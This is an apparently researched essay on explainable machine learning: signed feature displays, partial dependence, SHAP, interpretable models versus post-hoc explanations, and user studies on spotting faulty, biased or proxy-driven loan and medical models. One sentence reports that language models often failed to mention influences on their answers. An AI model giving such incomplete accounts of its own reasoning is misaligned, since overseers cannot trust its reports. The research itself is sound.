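The simplest way to show which way a feature pushes the prediction is a coefficient with a plus or minus sign, which is the feature's weight in a model that adds up weighted features. If a lender prints +10 beside "missed payment", anyone can read it.

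Partial dependence works for opaque models too. The software sets one feature to the same value in every case, leaves everything else as it was, and averages the outputs:

partial dependence of feature j at value v = average output after setting feature j to v in every case

Plotting this average for each possible value gives a curve. If everyone in the loan example had a clean record, the mean score would be 46, and if everyone had missed a payment, it would be 56. The curve slopes up, but a lender would expect it to slope down.

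A shape function is the equivalent for an additive model, whose output is a constant plus one function per feature:

output = constant + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

A shape function can bend, so its graph can show, for instance, a score that rises with age until 50 and then falls, which a single plus or minus sign could not show. In an additive model, a feature's shape function and its partial dependence curve have the same shape and differ only in height. The shape function is part of the model, while the partial dependence curve is a post-hoc summary of the model's outputs.

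The SHAP summary plot shows the individual Shapley values that the ranking averages. Each feature has a row, with a dot for each case. The dot's horizontal position shows the Shapley value, and its colour shows the feature's value, typically red for high and blue for low. In the row for missed payments, the red dots would all be at +8 and the blue ones at −2.

All four displays show the wrong sign, but some take more effort to read than others. A reader of the summary plot has to notice that red lies on the right, and remember that red means a missed payment and right means a higher score. The meaning of a plus depends on what the model predicts. If the lender's model predicted the risk of default instead of creditworthiness, the same fault would appear as a minus.

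### The asthma graph

Clinical researchers found a wrong sign of this kind in the pneumonia model that Weld describes, which Rich Caruana and colleagues published in 2015. The model added up contributions from single features and some pairs of features, so its users could inspect a separate graph for asthma. That graph showed a lower contribution to the predicted risk of death for patients with asthma than for patients without it. A hospital that used the model to decide who could safely go home would have sent asthma patients home more readily.

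The model had learned a real pattern in its records. Asthma patients had died less often, probably because they were treated sooner. Weld explains that features are often correlated and a learning algorithm extracts as much signal as it can from the ones it has, so a recorded feature ends up representing others that nobody included. Here the asthma entry partly represented prompt treatment. People who spot such a problem can try to correct it, for example by adding the missing feature.

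An importance ranking would probably have hidden the fault. Doctors expect asthma to matter in a pneumonia patient, so seeing it on the list would have suggested that the model had learned relevant medical knowledge. Permutation importance would also have been positive, because patients in the test data had received the same prompt care and the asthma feature made the predictions more accurate.

But to recognise the downward step as a fault, a reader had to know already that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Someone without that medical knowledge could have read the graph correctly and seen nothing wrong. A sign showing the direction of a feature's effect adds little for readers who don't know which direction to expect. Most people know which way a missed payment should count, but far fewer could say which way a blood test result should push a prediction.

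Expectations about a feature's direction can also produce false alarms. In product reviews, the word "problems" can indicate a positive review, perhaps because satisfied buyers write that they had no problems. Surprising directions are worth investigating, but some turn out to be sound.

### When the average direction misleads

Suppose a different lender adds 10 points for part-time work if the applicant is a man and subtracts 10 if she is a woman. Half of the applicants are men, and half of each sex work part-time. Setting everyone to part-time raises the men's scores by 10 and lowers the women's by 10, so the average doesn't change and the partial dependence curve is flat. A reader would conclude that part-time work has no effect, although it changes the score of every part-time applicant.

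The result can be worse when the groups are unequal, because the curve then looks informative. If 80% of the applicants were men, the average effect would be 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = +6, and part-time work would appear on the display to help people in general.

In the equal-sized case, the unsigned ranking is a better warning than the signed curve. The Shapley value for part-time work is +2.5 for half the applicants and −2.5 for the rest, so its mean absolute value is 2.5. A feature with a flat curve and substantial importance probably has effects that cancel out. The SHAP summary plot would also look odd, with red and blue dots mixed on both sides.

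A reader needs individual curves to see the effects themselves. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds. A ceteris-paribus profile shows how the output for one case changes as one feature changes and the others stay fixed. An individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot puts many of these profiles on the same graph. For the part-time rule, half of the lines would rise by 10 and half would fall by 10. Colouring the lines by sex, or drawing separate partial dependence curves for men and women, would then show which sex gains and which loses. But it is hard to know which groups to compare. An analyst who sees the lines cross can try one feature after another, while a reader who gets only the average curve has no reason to look for differences between groups.

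Partial dependence can also mislead when features are correlated, because it uses predictions for cases that could never exist. Suppose there are ten applicants, nine of them aged 25 with up to five years in their current job and one aged 60 with thirty years. To draw the curve at thirty years, the software gives that job history to all ten, including the 25-year-olds. The training data included no one like that, so the model's outputs for them may be arbitrary. If the model gives each of them 20 points and the 60-year-old 70, the curve at thirty years is 25, although the only real applicant with that history scored 70. A reader could easily mistake the low point for a penalty on staying in a job for a long time. The usual version of SHAP also varies features independently, so it can rely on the same kind of impossible cases.

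Coefficients don't require imaginary cases, but when features are correlated, the sign of a single coefficient can be hard to interpret on its own. If missed payments and late fees nearly always occur together, a fitted model might add 10 points for the first and subtract 25 for the second, so nearly everyone who misses a payment would lose 15 points. The plus sign on missed payments resembles the fault in the loan model but has almost no practical effect.

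### What people do with the signs

The arithmetic strongly supports signed displays, but the evidence from readers is thinner and less favourable. Several seemingly relevant studies changed something else along with the sign. *Are Explanations Helpful?* (Wang and Yin, 2021) compared four kinds of explanation in two tasks, predicting whether a defendant would reoffend and predicting what type of forest covers a piece of land. The explanations were a global ranking of feature importance, a list of signed contributions to a single prediction, similar past cases, and counterfactuals, which describe a change that would alter the prediction. The signed contributions met more of the researchers' goals in the reoffending task, where participants had some prior knowledge. In the forest task, many of the explanations met none of the goals. Since the signed display was local and the unsigned one was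 global, the advantage could have come from either difference. The goals were understanding, awareness of uncertainty and appropriate trust, which differ considerably from finding a planted fault.

In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) added permutation importance, partial dependence and SHAP to DashAI, a program that lets people build models without programming, and tested it with ten novices and ten experts. All 20 could generate and analyse a permutation ranking, 18 managed a partial dependence curve and 16 a SHAP explanation of a single case. The order fits the idea that displays that show direction take more effort, but each gap is only two people. Participants rated the explanations highly for usefulness and accuracy, and novices tended to be more positive than experts. Everyone used all three methods, there was no group without explanations, and nobody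 had to find a fault, so the study is mainly evidence about whether people can operate the tool.

Kaufman and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of showing the sign. They surveyed 818 people, most of them with little or no knowledge of machine learning, about a model that recommended loans and strongly favoured men. In one experiment, two groups saw ceteris-paribus profiles for the same seven loan scenarios. Participants could work out each feature's direction from the slope of its curve. One group could also hover over a curve to see the prediction and the feature's signed contribution, such as +0.07 for an age of 55. This group understood the model better, by 0.68 standard deviations, and perceived more bias, by 0.22 standard deviations.

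Understanding improved considerably, but it is less clear how much of the improvement came from showing the sign, because the size of the contribution and the prediction were made explicit at the same time, and one of the three comprehension questions asked only whether the model would approve the loan. Perceived bias rose less, and this could mean that the printed numbers made people either better at recognising bias or just more suspicious, since no group saw these two displays with a fair model. A separate experiment with a different display did include a fair model. People perceived less bias in it, by 0.33 standard deviations, although some called it discriminatory just because its inputs included sex and age.

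The displays might also have made little difference to perceived bias because every participant saw a man and a woman who were identical in all other respects, one approved and the other refused. Participants could have recognised the discrimination from that pair without reading the curves.

More directional information can even make people notice less bias. In their last experiment, Kaufman and colleagues started from a display with bars and signed contributions. One version added profile curves for each feature on mouse-over, and the other removed the axes to simplify the display. People who got the curves perceived less bias, by 0.27 standard deviations, while the two groups' understanding was almost the same. Because the versions differed in both curves and axes, clutter may have caused the difference in perceived bias.

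The largest test found a clearer disadvantage. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), a research note from the United Kingdom's Financial Conduct Authority, reports an experiment in which 8,860 adults chose whether to accept or challenge five credit decisions made by an algorithm. They knew the algorithm could make mistakes, and they earned money for correct answers. One group saw only a description of the available data, with its sources and the averages for past applicants. A second group saw which features the algorithm had considered, how important each was and which way it pushed the decision. A third group saw this plus the averages and sources, and a fourth also saw the exact decision rule.

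Two of the decisions contained flawed reasoning. In one, the algorithm refused an applicant with an income of £180,000 based solely on a debt collection account. In the other, it did not take into account relevant facts such as an income of £280,000. Two further decisions were correct, which makes it possible to estimate false alarms. The d′ values below are approximate because they are calculated from the published group averages, and particularly because the false-alarm rates are so close to zero.

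| Explanation | Caught reliance on one feature | Caught ignored features | Challenged correct decisions | d′ for each flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 77% | 51% | 5% | 2.4 and 1.7 |
| Importance and direction | 71% | 40% | 4% | 2.3 and 1.5 |
| Importance, direction and data | 71% | 36% | 5% | 2.2 and 1.3 |
| All of these and the decision rule | 59% | 31% | 5% | 1.9 and 1.1 |

People who saw importance and direction caught each of the two flaws less often. For the first flaw, their d′ was almost the same as the data-only group's, so they may mostly have become less inclined to object. The decision rule reduced detection more, and the steady false-alarm rate suggests that people became worse at telling flawed decisions from sound ones. Belton and colleagues suggest that readers who see an algorithm's logic may check whether it followed that logic and forget to ask whether the logic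 makes sense, but their experiment was not designed to test this. Importance and direction did help slightly with a fifth decision, which rested on an incorrect entry in the applicant's data. Of the people who saw them, 94% challenged that decision, compared with 92% of the data-only group.

The result doesn't settle whether showing direction helps people notice when a feature pushes the prediction the wrong way, because neither flaw was of that kind. The display showed that debt collection accounts count against an applicant, as most people would expect. In the data-only group, 86% correctly answered that having fewer such accounts makes approval more likely, without being told the direction. Those who saw importance and direction did only 2 percentage points better. People can guess the direction when a model behaves sensibly. Showing it could be most useful when a model does something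 unexpected, such as rewarding missed payments, because common sense would then have led most of these people to the wrong answer.

Showing a plus or minus sign beside a feature helps only if people read it. In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023) tested how well people understood LIME and SHAP explanations of a model for apartment prices. In a trial run, participants tended to interpret labels such as "crime rate" according to their own ideas and paid too little attention to what the explanation showed. The researchers therefore renamed the features F1 to F5 for the main study of 46 people with technical backgrounds. This was a sensible way to measure whether people can read the displays, but participants could not spot an objectionable feature because they didn't know what the features were. Explanations used in practice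 keep their labels, so a reader may see "missed payment: +10" and misremember it as a penalty.

Researchers have mostly tested the relevant factors separately or in combination. *Exploring the Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems* examines scope, while *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) varied the number of features and the transparency of otherwise identical models in experiments with 3,800 people. The direction of a feature's effect gets less attention. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, classifies both permutation scores and coefficients as global feature importance, although only coefficients have a sign to show direction.

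No published experiment appears to have tested how well people detect objectionable features and flawed reasoning across every combination of interpretable or opaque models, global or local explanations, and signed or unsigned displays. Even a simpler experiment comparing only signed and unsigned displays seems to be missing. It would show some people "missed payment: +10" and others "missed payment: 10", include a sound model for comparison, and ask everyone to name anything that was wrong.

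## Interpretable models against explanations of opaque models

Clinical researchers could spot the asthma fault because they could read the pneumonia model. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that developers should use readable models whenever a decision can seriously harm someone, instead of training an opaque model and explaining it afterwards. She gives three main reasons: a post-hoc explanation cannot be wholly faithful to the model, an unfaithful explanation can hide a flaw, and a readable model often predicts just as well on tabular data (a row for each case and a column for each feature).

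### Where post-hoc explanations fall short

The first premise, that a simpler explanation must differ somewhere from the model it explains, can almost be proved. Rudin defines an explanation as a second model that is supposed to replicate most of the first one's behaviour. If it matched everything the first model computed, the first model would have been interpretable all along, and nobody would need it. An explanation that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong about it 10% of the time, and readers usually can't tell which cases those are.

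However, many post-hoc explanations describe the model's outputs directly rather than approximating the model. A lender using an opaque model could tell an applicant that it would have approved her if she were under 60, and anyone with access to the model could confirm this by changing her age and running it again. A partial dependence curve is also an exact average of the model's outputs. These explanations can be true and still reveal little about the rest of the model. Rudin suggests calling many of them "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations. A more defensible version of her premise is that any account simpler than the model is wrong somewhere or incomplete.

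An unfaithful explanation can also raise a false alarm. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict reoffending. ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that race mattered even after accounting for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race, beyond its correlation with age and criminal history. In that case, race may have mattered in ProPublica's model only because it compensated for nonlinear patterns that a linear model cannot fit. Outsiders cannot check this because the COMPAS formula is a trade secret. Even if Rudin is right, COMPAS could still produce unequal results for different groups.

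An explanation can match a model's outputs closely and still give the wrong reasons. For example, someone can predict most of the invented lender's decisions from income alone but miss both faults. An explanation can also leave out an objectionable feature that the model uses, much as the language models in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) often failed to mention influences on their answers. Someone must therefore check that an explanation is faithful to the model before people rely on it.

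Readers may not notice when an explanation is unfaithful. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) asked 1,058 online participants to guess people's ages from photographs. Most saw a model's guess, and some also saw a heatmap. The heatmap came from the model itself, from a different model that had learned to rely on backgrounds, or from a random process that highlighted areas away from the face. Average errors were 8.0, 8.5 and 8.7 years respectively, and 8.4 years for people who saw the guess without a heatmap. None of these differences was statistically significant. Participants rated the heatmaps 5.37, 5.05 and 4.71 out of 7, but one question covered both how easy the explanations were to understand and whether they seemed reasonable, so the ratings may overstate how sensible people found them. Some participants noticed the problem, including one who called the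 highlights "totally out of whack, like on the wall", but the faulty heatmaps did not significantly reduce how closely people followed the model.

Even a faithful heatmap shows only which parts of an image a model used. Rudin gives the example of a husky photograph whose heatmap for the label "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as its heatmap for "transverse flute".

Post-hoc explanations can still expose some flaws. Rudin discusses a neural network for X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable", which appeared in some images and indicated the type of equipment. She writes that an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", would have revealed this. Her argument is a good reason not to treat a post-hoc explanation that reveals no problems as proof that a model is sound, but it doesn't show that such explanations are useless for finding faults.

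### Accuracy and public preferences

Rudin's main example of an accurate interpretable model is a rule list that an algorithm called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
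- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Rudin reports that the rule list and COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors, have similar error rates on the Broward County data. The rule list is also much easier to challenge. Anyone can see that, among 18-year-olds with no record, it predicts arrest for men but not for women, and can object to the use of sex or age.

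In a 2018 credit-scoring competition run by the company FICO, organisers asked entrants to build an opaque model and then explain it. According to Rudin, interpretable models did just as well as opaque ones, and an additive model won a prize. Her evidence comes largely from projects she worked on, but another team found a similar result. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues trained two models to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The additive model was 90.7% accurate on test data, and the opaque model, made of many decision trees, was 90.4% accurate.

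Rudin also offers a theoretical reason to expect such results. Different algorithms often reach similar accuracy on the same data, which suggests that there are often many models that predict nearly as well as the best one. She calls these models the Rashomon set. A large and varied set probably includes a model that people can read. This makes it reasonable to look for one, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists or that developers can find it.

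The argument is weaker for images and text. A single pixel means nothing by itself, so nobody could make sense of a short list of pixel weights. Rudin's alternative is a neural network that compares parts of a new photograph with parts of training photographs, such as one sparrow's throat with another's, and adds up the similarities to choose a label. She reports that these networks are about as accurate as the opaque ones they were built from. The comparisons determine the output, but a reader can't tell whether two throats matched because of colour, shape or lighting.

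She gives no comparable example for systems that interpret free text, and more detailed explanations of such systems may not help people much. In *Understanding the Effect of Algorithm Transparency of Model Explanations* (2024), participants judged whether a system had correctly turned an English question into a database query. Their overall accuracy was similar whether the explanations revealed more or less of the system's workings. They recognised about 70% of correct queries and were significantly worse at recognising incorrect ones.

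Whether interpretability reduces accuracy matters politically, because people appear willing to give up interpretability if it does. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people. In samples representative of the United States and the United Kingdom, participants rated the importance of understandable AI at 3.70 and 3.68 out of 5 across a range of uses. They cared more when the stakes were high or when the AI allocated something scarce, such as jobs or medical care. But when they had to choose between interpretability and accuracy, they favoured accuracy, particularly in those same situations. These were stated attitudes about hypothetical systems, so they may not predict how people would react if a real system refused them something.

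Rudin proposes that governments ban an opaque model from certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable one exists. Her weaker proposal is to make organisations that introduce opaque models report the accuracy of interpretable methods on the same task. Either rule would keep the public from giving up interpretability for no gain in accuracy.

### What makes a model readable

A model isn't readable just because its developer can print it. The number of features is an obvious limit, and Rudin cites the psychological estimate that people can handle about seven items at once, give or take two. Algorithms like CORELS keep models short by charging for size. They look for the model that minimises:

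share of training cases misclassified + λ × size of the model

λ is the extra error a developer will accept to make the model one rule shorter. If λ is 0.01, a list of three rules that misclassifies 33% of cases scores 0.33 + 0.03 = 0.36, and a list of eight rules that misclassifies 30% scores 0.30 + 0.08 = 0.38. The algorithm picks the shorter list because it has the lower score, even though it makes more errors.

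Interactions also make models harder to read. In an additive model, people can examine one feature at a time, but if age matters differently for men and women, they have to consider age and sex together. Eight features form 28 pairs, and a model may use any of them. Rule lists can express interactions briefly, as in "a man aged 18 to 20", but each rule applies only when none of the rules above it do.

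Readers also need inputs they can understand. Salih and Wang (2024), in *Are Linear Regression Models White Box and Interpretable?*, point out that developers often rescale features before training, which removes the original units. A lender might report that income adds 8 points per standard deviation, but this means little to a reader who doesn't know how many pounds a standard deviation is.

Correlated inputs, such as missed payments and late fees, cause a more serious problem because they can give a weight a misleading sign. In the apartment-price experiments in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, one model gave the total number of rooms a negative weight because it was correlated with the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. The researchers note that participants might have mistaken this for an error. A model with 30 correlated inputs could contain many such signs, and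 someone who read every weight might still be unable to tell a real fault from a harmless adjustment for correlation.

Salih and Wang conclude that simple models need explaining as much as complex ones. They are right that correlated inputs make a linear model harder to interpret, but their claim that such a model cannot explain an individual decision is too strong. Multiplying each weight by an applicant's value for that input shows exactly how the model reached her score. Correlation also distorts many explanations of opaque models, so it is no reason to prefer those explanations. Salih and Wang did not test how well people understand either simple models or explanations of opaque ones.

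### Apartment prices with visible and hidden weights

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* reports the largest test of whether people benefit from seeing inside a model. In four preregistered experiments, with hypotheses recorded in advance, 3,800 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk estimated New York apartment prices with help from a linear model. The model used either two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. Some participants saw the model's weights along with its prediction, and others saw only the prediction. Everyone saw the same apartments with all eight features listed, and the two models' rounded predictions were identical for the ordinary apartments.

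The two-feature model was simple enough to fit on one line:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

In the first experiment, participants trained on ten apartments and then considered twelve more. For each of the twelve, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and estimated the actual price. The last two apartments were unusual. One, which the researchers invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The formula gives a price of $1,516,000, including $700,000 for the second and third bathrooms.

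People were best at predicting the output of the model with two features and visible weights. Seeing the weights improved people's predictions by about 0.6 standard deviations when the model had two features, but worsened them by about 0.2 when it had eight. These effect sizes are approximate calculations from the paper's test statistics, because it gives group averages only in charts.

Being able to predict the model did not help people use it well. On ordinary apartments, people would have done better to simply follow the model, but those who saw the small model with visible weights followed it no more closely than those who saw the eight-feature model with hidden weights (p = 0.5). On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who saw weights stayed closer to the model's inflated price, by about $37,000 in the first experiment. The table shows the results for this apartment in all four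 experiments.

| Experiment | People compared | What was different | Effect of visible weights on how far people moved from the model's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 998 | Original New York prices | 0.19 standard deviations less (p = 0.003) |
| 2 | 598 | Prices divided by ten | 0.34 less (p < 0.001) |
| 3 | 802 | People gave their own estimates before seeing the model | No clear difference (p = 0.85) |
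| 4, no warning | 397 | People did not guess the model's output first | 0.37 less (p < 0.001) |
| 4, with warning | 403 | A message pointed out the unusual layout | No clear difference (p = 0.996) |

The other unusual apartment in the first two experiments had one bedroom and two bathrooms. People who saw the model's weights did not stay significantly closer to its price for this apartment, but they estimated the actual sale price less accurately.

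A general increase in trust doesn't fully explain the result. In the first experiment, people who saw weights followed the model slightly less closely on ordinary apartments (p = 0.016), where its advice was useful, and more closely on the apartment with three bathrooms, where its advice was bad. The second experiment showed the same pattern less clearly, but in the third, people who saw weights followed the model more closely on ordinary apartments.

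The researchers suspected information overload, meaning that people who were busy with the weights might not notice that an apartment was odd. They also considered anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already in view. In the first two experiments, people estimated the price with their guess of the model's output still on the screen, and those who could simulate the model well had entered a high figure. The fourth experiment removed that step, but the harmful effect remained. Half of the participants in that experiment also saw a red message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. With this message, visible weights no longer made a difference for the apartment with three bathrooms in 726 square feet. For a stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, the effect fell from 0.35 to 0.16 standard deviations, a drop that could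 be due to chance.

The warning's effect shows that attention matters, but the evidence for overload is less conclusive. The fourth experiment used only the two-feature model, so the display that was supposed to overload people contained just two weights and a constant. Overload should also have made eight weights clearly more harmful than two, but the researchers saw no strong effect of the number of features on error detection. Perhaps the worked calculation led people to check the arithmetic instead of the apartment. The warning would have helped in that case too, because it told them exactly what to look at.

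These experiments concern wrong outputs on unusual cases. None of the features was objectionable, and the researchers did not ask participants to say what was wrong with the model or judge whether its reasoning was acceptable. The model did have a fault, since it added $350,000 for every extra bathroom no matter how few bedrooms there were. The researchers used the visible weights to find this fault and design the unusual apartments. Visible weights can therefore help people look for faults, even though they can distract people who are estimating a price.

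Nobody appears to have published a direct replication in 2025 or 2026. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) compared visible and hidden models for predicting bicycle demand and found no significant difference in people's accuracy (p = 0.090). In the Financial Conduct Authority's credit experiment, as in the original apartment study, people caught fewer flawed decisions when they saw the exact decision rule. This suggests that the problem isn't confined to apartments, although one of the flaws people had to catch was the omission of relevant facts, which they could notice without judging any weights.

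### Better understanding and misplaced trust

People can also learn about a model by experimenting with it. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, tested this with 199 participants and a linear model for university admissions. The model considered 15 facts about each applicant, including three that the researchers added to test comprehension. Some participants saw a "white-box" display, a bar chart of how each weighted fact contributed to the decision. Others saw only the facts and the decision. Within each group, some could change an applicant's details and watch the decision update, while others browsed fixed examples.

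Both the white-box display and the interactive one improved scores on a quiz about the model. The interactive display was more effective but took more time. It also made people feel they understood the model better, which the white-box display did not. Developers can offer this kind of interaction for an opaque model too. For example, a person could change an applicant's age and see whether the decision changes, without reading any weights.

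Neither display affected trust in the algorithm, and people who understood it better trusted it neither more nor less. That isn't necessarily a failure, because Cheng and colleagues did not compare a sound model with a flawed one, so participants who understood the model may have had no good reason to change their minds about it.

In a study published in 2020, Kaur and colleagues observed 11 professional data scientists at work and surveyed another 197. Six of the 11 used an additive model with a graph for each feature, and five used SHAP with the opaque model. The researchers had planted several problems in the data. For 10% of the high earners, for example, they replaced the person's age with 38, the average, so the models' predictions jumped at that age. This is flawed reasoning about a legitimate feature. Only four of the 11 identified the problem, even though the researchers asked them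 directly about the relationship between age and income.

Three people noticed that two features contained the same information about education, and one noticed that the data listed the same kind of federal job under three different names. Ten recognised that a model trained on 1994 data might not work well today, but they could have worked that out without any explanation. With so few people, the percentages are very uncertain. The two groups also used different models and different charts, so comparing them could not isolate the benefit of an interpretable model.

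Few participants could accurately describe what the charts showed, even though the researchers gave them standard tutorials. Some trusted the tools because they were publicly available. Participants also leaned towards deploying models after noticing suspicious results, and even when the researchers showed them explanations altered to make no sense. More experienced data scientists did this less.

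## Recognising protected features, proxies and irrelevant cues

The data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study at least knew to look at age and income. In ordinary use nobody tells readers which features to check, so what they find depends on what they already know. A reader can object to the line "over 60: −16" as long as she knows that lenders should not penalise age. To object to a proxy, a permitted feature that carries information about a protected one, she must also know that the two are correlated. An irrelevant cue, such as a hospital tag on an X-ray, may have no label, so she has to spot it in the picture and realise that it has nothing to do with the diagnosis.

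### A proxy for age

Suppose the lender removes age from the loan model and puts another feature in its place, with the same weight:

score = 40 + 20 (high income) + 10 (missed payment) − 16 (first account opened over 35 years ago)

The new feature is true of 80% of applicants over 60 and 10% of everyone else. The average gap it creates between the two groups is:

gap = weight × (share of older applicants with the feature − share of others with it)

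This gives −16 × (0.8 − 0.1) = −16 × 0.7 = −11.2 points. Although the lender has removed age from the model, 70% of the age penalty remains. If income and missed payments are still unrelated to the other features, the lender now approves 20% of applicants over 60, up from 10%, and 55% of the rest, down from 60%.

None of the displays contains the word "age". The list of signed weights has a line for old accounts, and a Shapley explanation subtracts 11.6 points for having one. Sensitivity explanations clearly exposed the original age penalty, but now they draw attention away from age. An applicant over 60 with a high income, a clean record and an old account still scores 44. According to her explanation, the lender would have approved her if she had opened her first account later. An investigator who changed her age and reran the model would get the same score and might conclude that the model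 does not discriminate by age.

An attentive reader could still work it out, since anyone who opened an account at 18 more than 35 years ago is at least 53. Other readers might object to the minus sign because lenders usually welcome a long credit history. They would be right to question the model, but would not have noticed that it penalises older people.

Extra information makes the proxy much easier to find:

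| Added to the display | What a reader can conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rates: 20% over 60, 55% for others | Older applicants do worse | Which feature is responsible |
| Share with an old account: 80% over 60, 10% for others | The feature partly stands in for age | How much it changes scores |
| Those shares and the signed weight | Old accounts cost older applicants 11.2 points more on average | Whether the lender has a good reason to use the feature |

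A lender can repeat the calculation for every feature. Income and missed payments give a gap of zero here because they are equally common in both groups. The calculation is most useful when the penalty is spread across several features. Four features with a weight of −4 each, all as closely tied to age as the old account, would together produce the same gap of 11.2 points, but none would stand out in a list.

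### Gender and women's colleges

Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested whether people can spot a proxy of this kind. They asked 350 people in the United States to judge whether loan applicants would repay on time, with advice from a model that favoured men. The loan records were real but did not include gender, which US lenders are not allowed to consider, so the researchers had to invent it for each applicant. Anyone looking for a proxy in real lending data may also lack applicants' gender.

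The researchers assigned genders so that 60% of the men and 40% of the women had repaid on time. One version of the model used gender directly. The other used the applicant's university, and some universities were women's colleges. Participants saw either gender or university, along with five other facts about the applicant. Some also saw a signed local explanation, in which a bar for each fact pointed towards "complete" or "late".

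After judging ten applicants, participants rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the AI was fair across genders. They also ticked their reasons for disagreeing with the AI, and the options included unfairness to applicants of different genders. Everyone then learned that the model had approved 60% of the men and 40% of the women, which breaks a rule of thumb that a disadvantaged group's approval rate should be at least 80% of the other group's. Some participants in the university groups also saw a chart of how strongly each university was associated with women or men. The others got only a general warning about proxies, with an example about postcodes and race. All participants then judged ten more applicants and answered the questions again.

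The table gives the changes in both answers. Asterisks mark changes that were statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

| Feature the model used | What the researchers added | Fairness rating | Share who cited unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Explanations | −0.89* | +33 points* |
| University | Explanations | +0.11 | −3 points |
| University | Approval rates and general warning, without explanations | −0.21 | +4 points |
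| University | Approval rates and chart, without explanations | −0.42* | +16 points* |
| University | Approval rates and general warning, with explanations | −0.43* | +3 points |
| University | Approval rates and chart, with explanations | −0.66* | +22 points* |

Explanations helped people notice that the model used gender but did not help them notice the proxy. Participants' written comments suggest that they understood whether a college counted for or against an applicant, but took this as information about the school's quality. People who saw a negative bar beside a women's college often gave a legitimate-sounding reason for it. One wrote that the applicant "didn't go to a good college", and another said of a mixed college that "the university is listed as a good one".

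The chart gave people the fact they were missing. A general warning about proxies helped much less, because people still had to work out which feature to suspect. One participant thought Bryn Mawr might be a women's college but did not know how to tell from the bars whether the prediction was biased.

The improvement after the disclosures is partly due to the study's design, because participants read that the model had failed a fairness test before they were asked whether it was fair. No participant judged all twenty applicants without a disclosure or saw a fair model, so the study cannot separate detecting bias from general suspicion. The contrast between the chart and the general warning is better evidence, since both groups had seen the approval rates. Goyal and colleagues also asked which features might have led to gender bias, which comes close to checking for right-reason hits, but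 their two measures of perceived fairness do not use the answers.

General trust in AI also mattered more when the bias was indirect. Participants who trusted AI more at the outset rated the university model as fairer, but trust made no significant difference to ratings of the model that used gender openly. (Explanations also made people agree more with the biased advice, whether or not they had noticed the bias.)

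### Six displays of the same biased model

The loan model in the study by Kaufman and colleagues used sex as a named feature, so participants did not need to recognise a proxy for it. The main part of the study divided 438 participants among six visualisations of the same seven loan scenarios. Four showed a signed contribution for each feature: LIME's bar chart, the ELI5 program's coloured table, and two SHAP displays, the waterfall plot (a stack of arrows) and the force plot (a single divided bar). With the other two, ceteris-paribus profiles and anchors, readers had to infer each feature's effect.

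| Visualisation | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-paribus profiles | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

People who understood the model better tended to trust it less, with a correlation of −0.28. Kaufman and colleagues examined whether perceived bias explained this, using a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a relationship runs through a third factor. Each additional point of comprehension was associated with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each point of perceived bias with 2.35 fewer points of trust. Together, these give a loss of about 0.63 points of trust per point of comprehension. The remaining direct link between comprehension and trust was +0.05, too small to distinguish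 from zero. On this account, people who understand a model better trust it less because they see that it is biased.

The mediation analysis is correlational, and careful people may both understand more and suspect more bias. The follow-up experiments support the link between perceived bias and trust more firmly. Participants who saw a fairer model trusted it 0.44 standard deviations more. But the display that added curves and lowered perceived bias also raised trust by 0.20 standard deviations, although the model was just as biased. A company could therefore gain some trust by choosing a display that makes bias harder to see.

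Perceived bias is also an imprecise measure of detection. The score rose when participants said the model included potentially discriminating factors or was unfair, but also when they said it used unnecessary features or omitted features it should have used. Someone can therefore score high without noticing anything about sex.

All six visualisations were local. Kaufman and colleagues chose them because they show how individual feature values shift a prediction. Participants had to infer the broader pattern from seven scenarios. The results don't show whether a global list of signed effects would have made the bias against women easier or harder to see.

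### Cues nobody thought to look for

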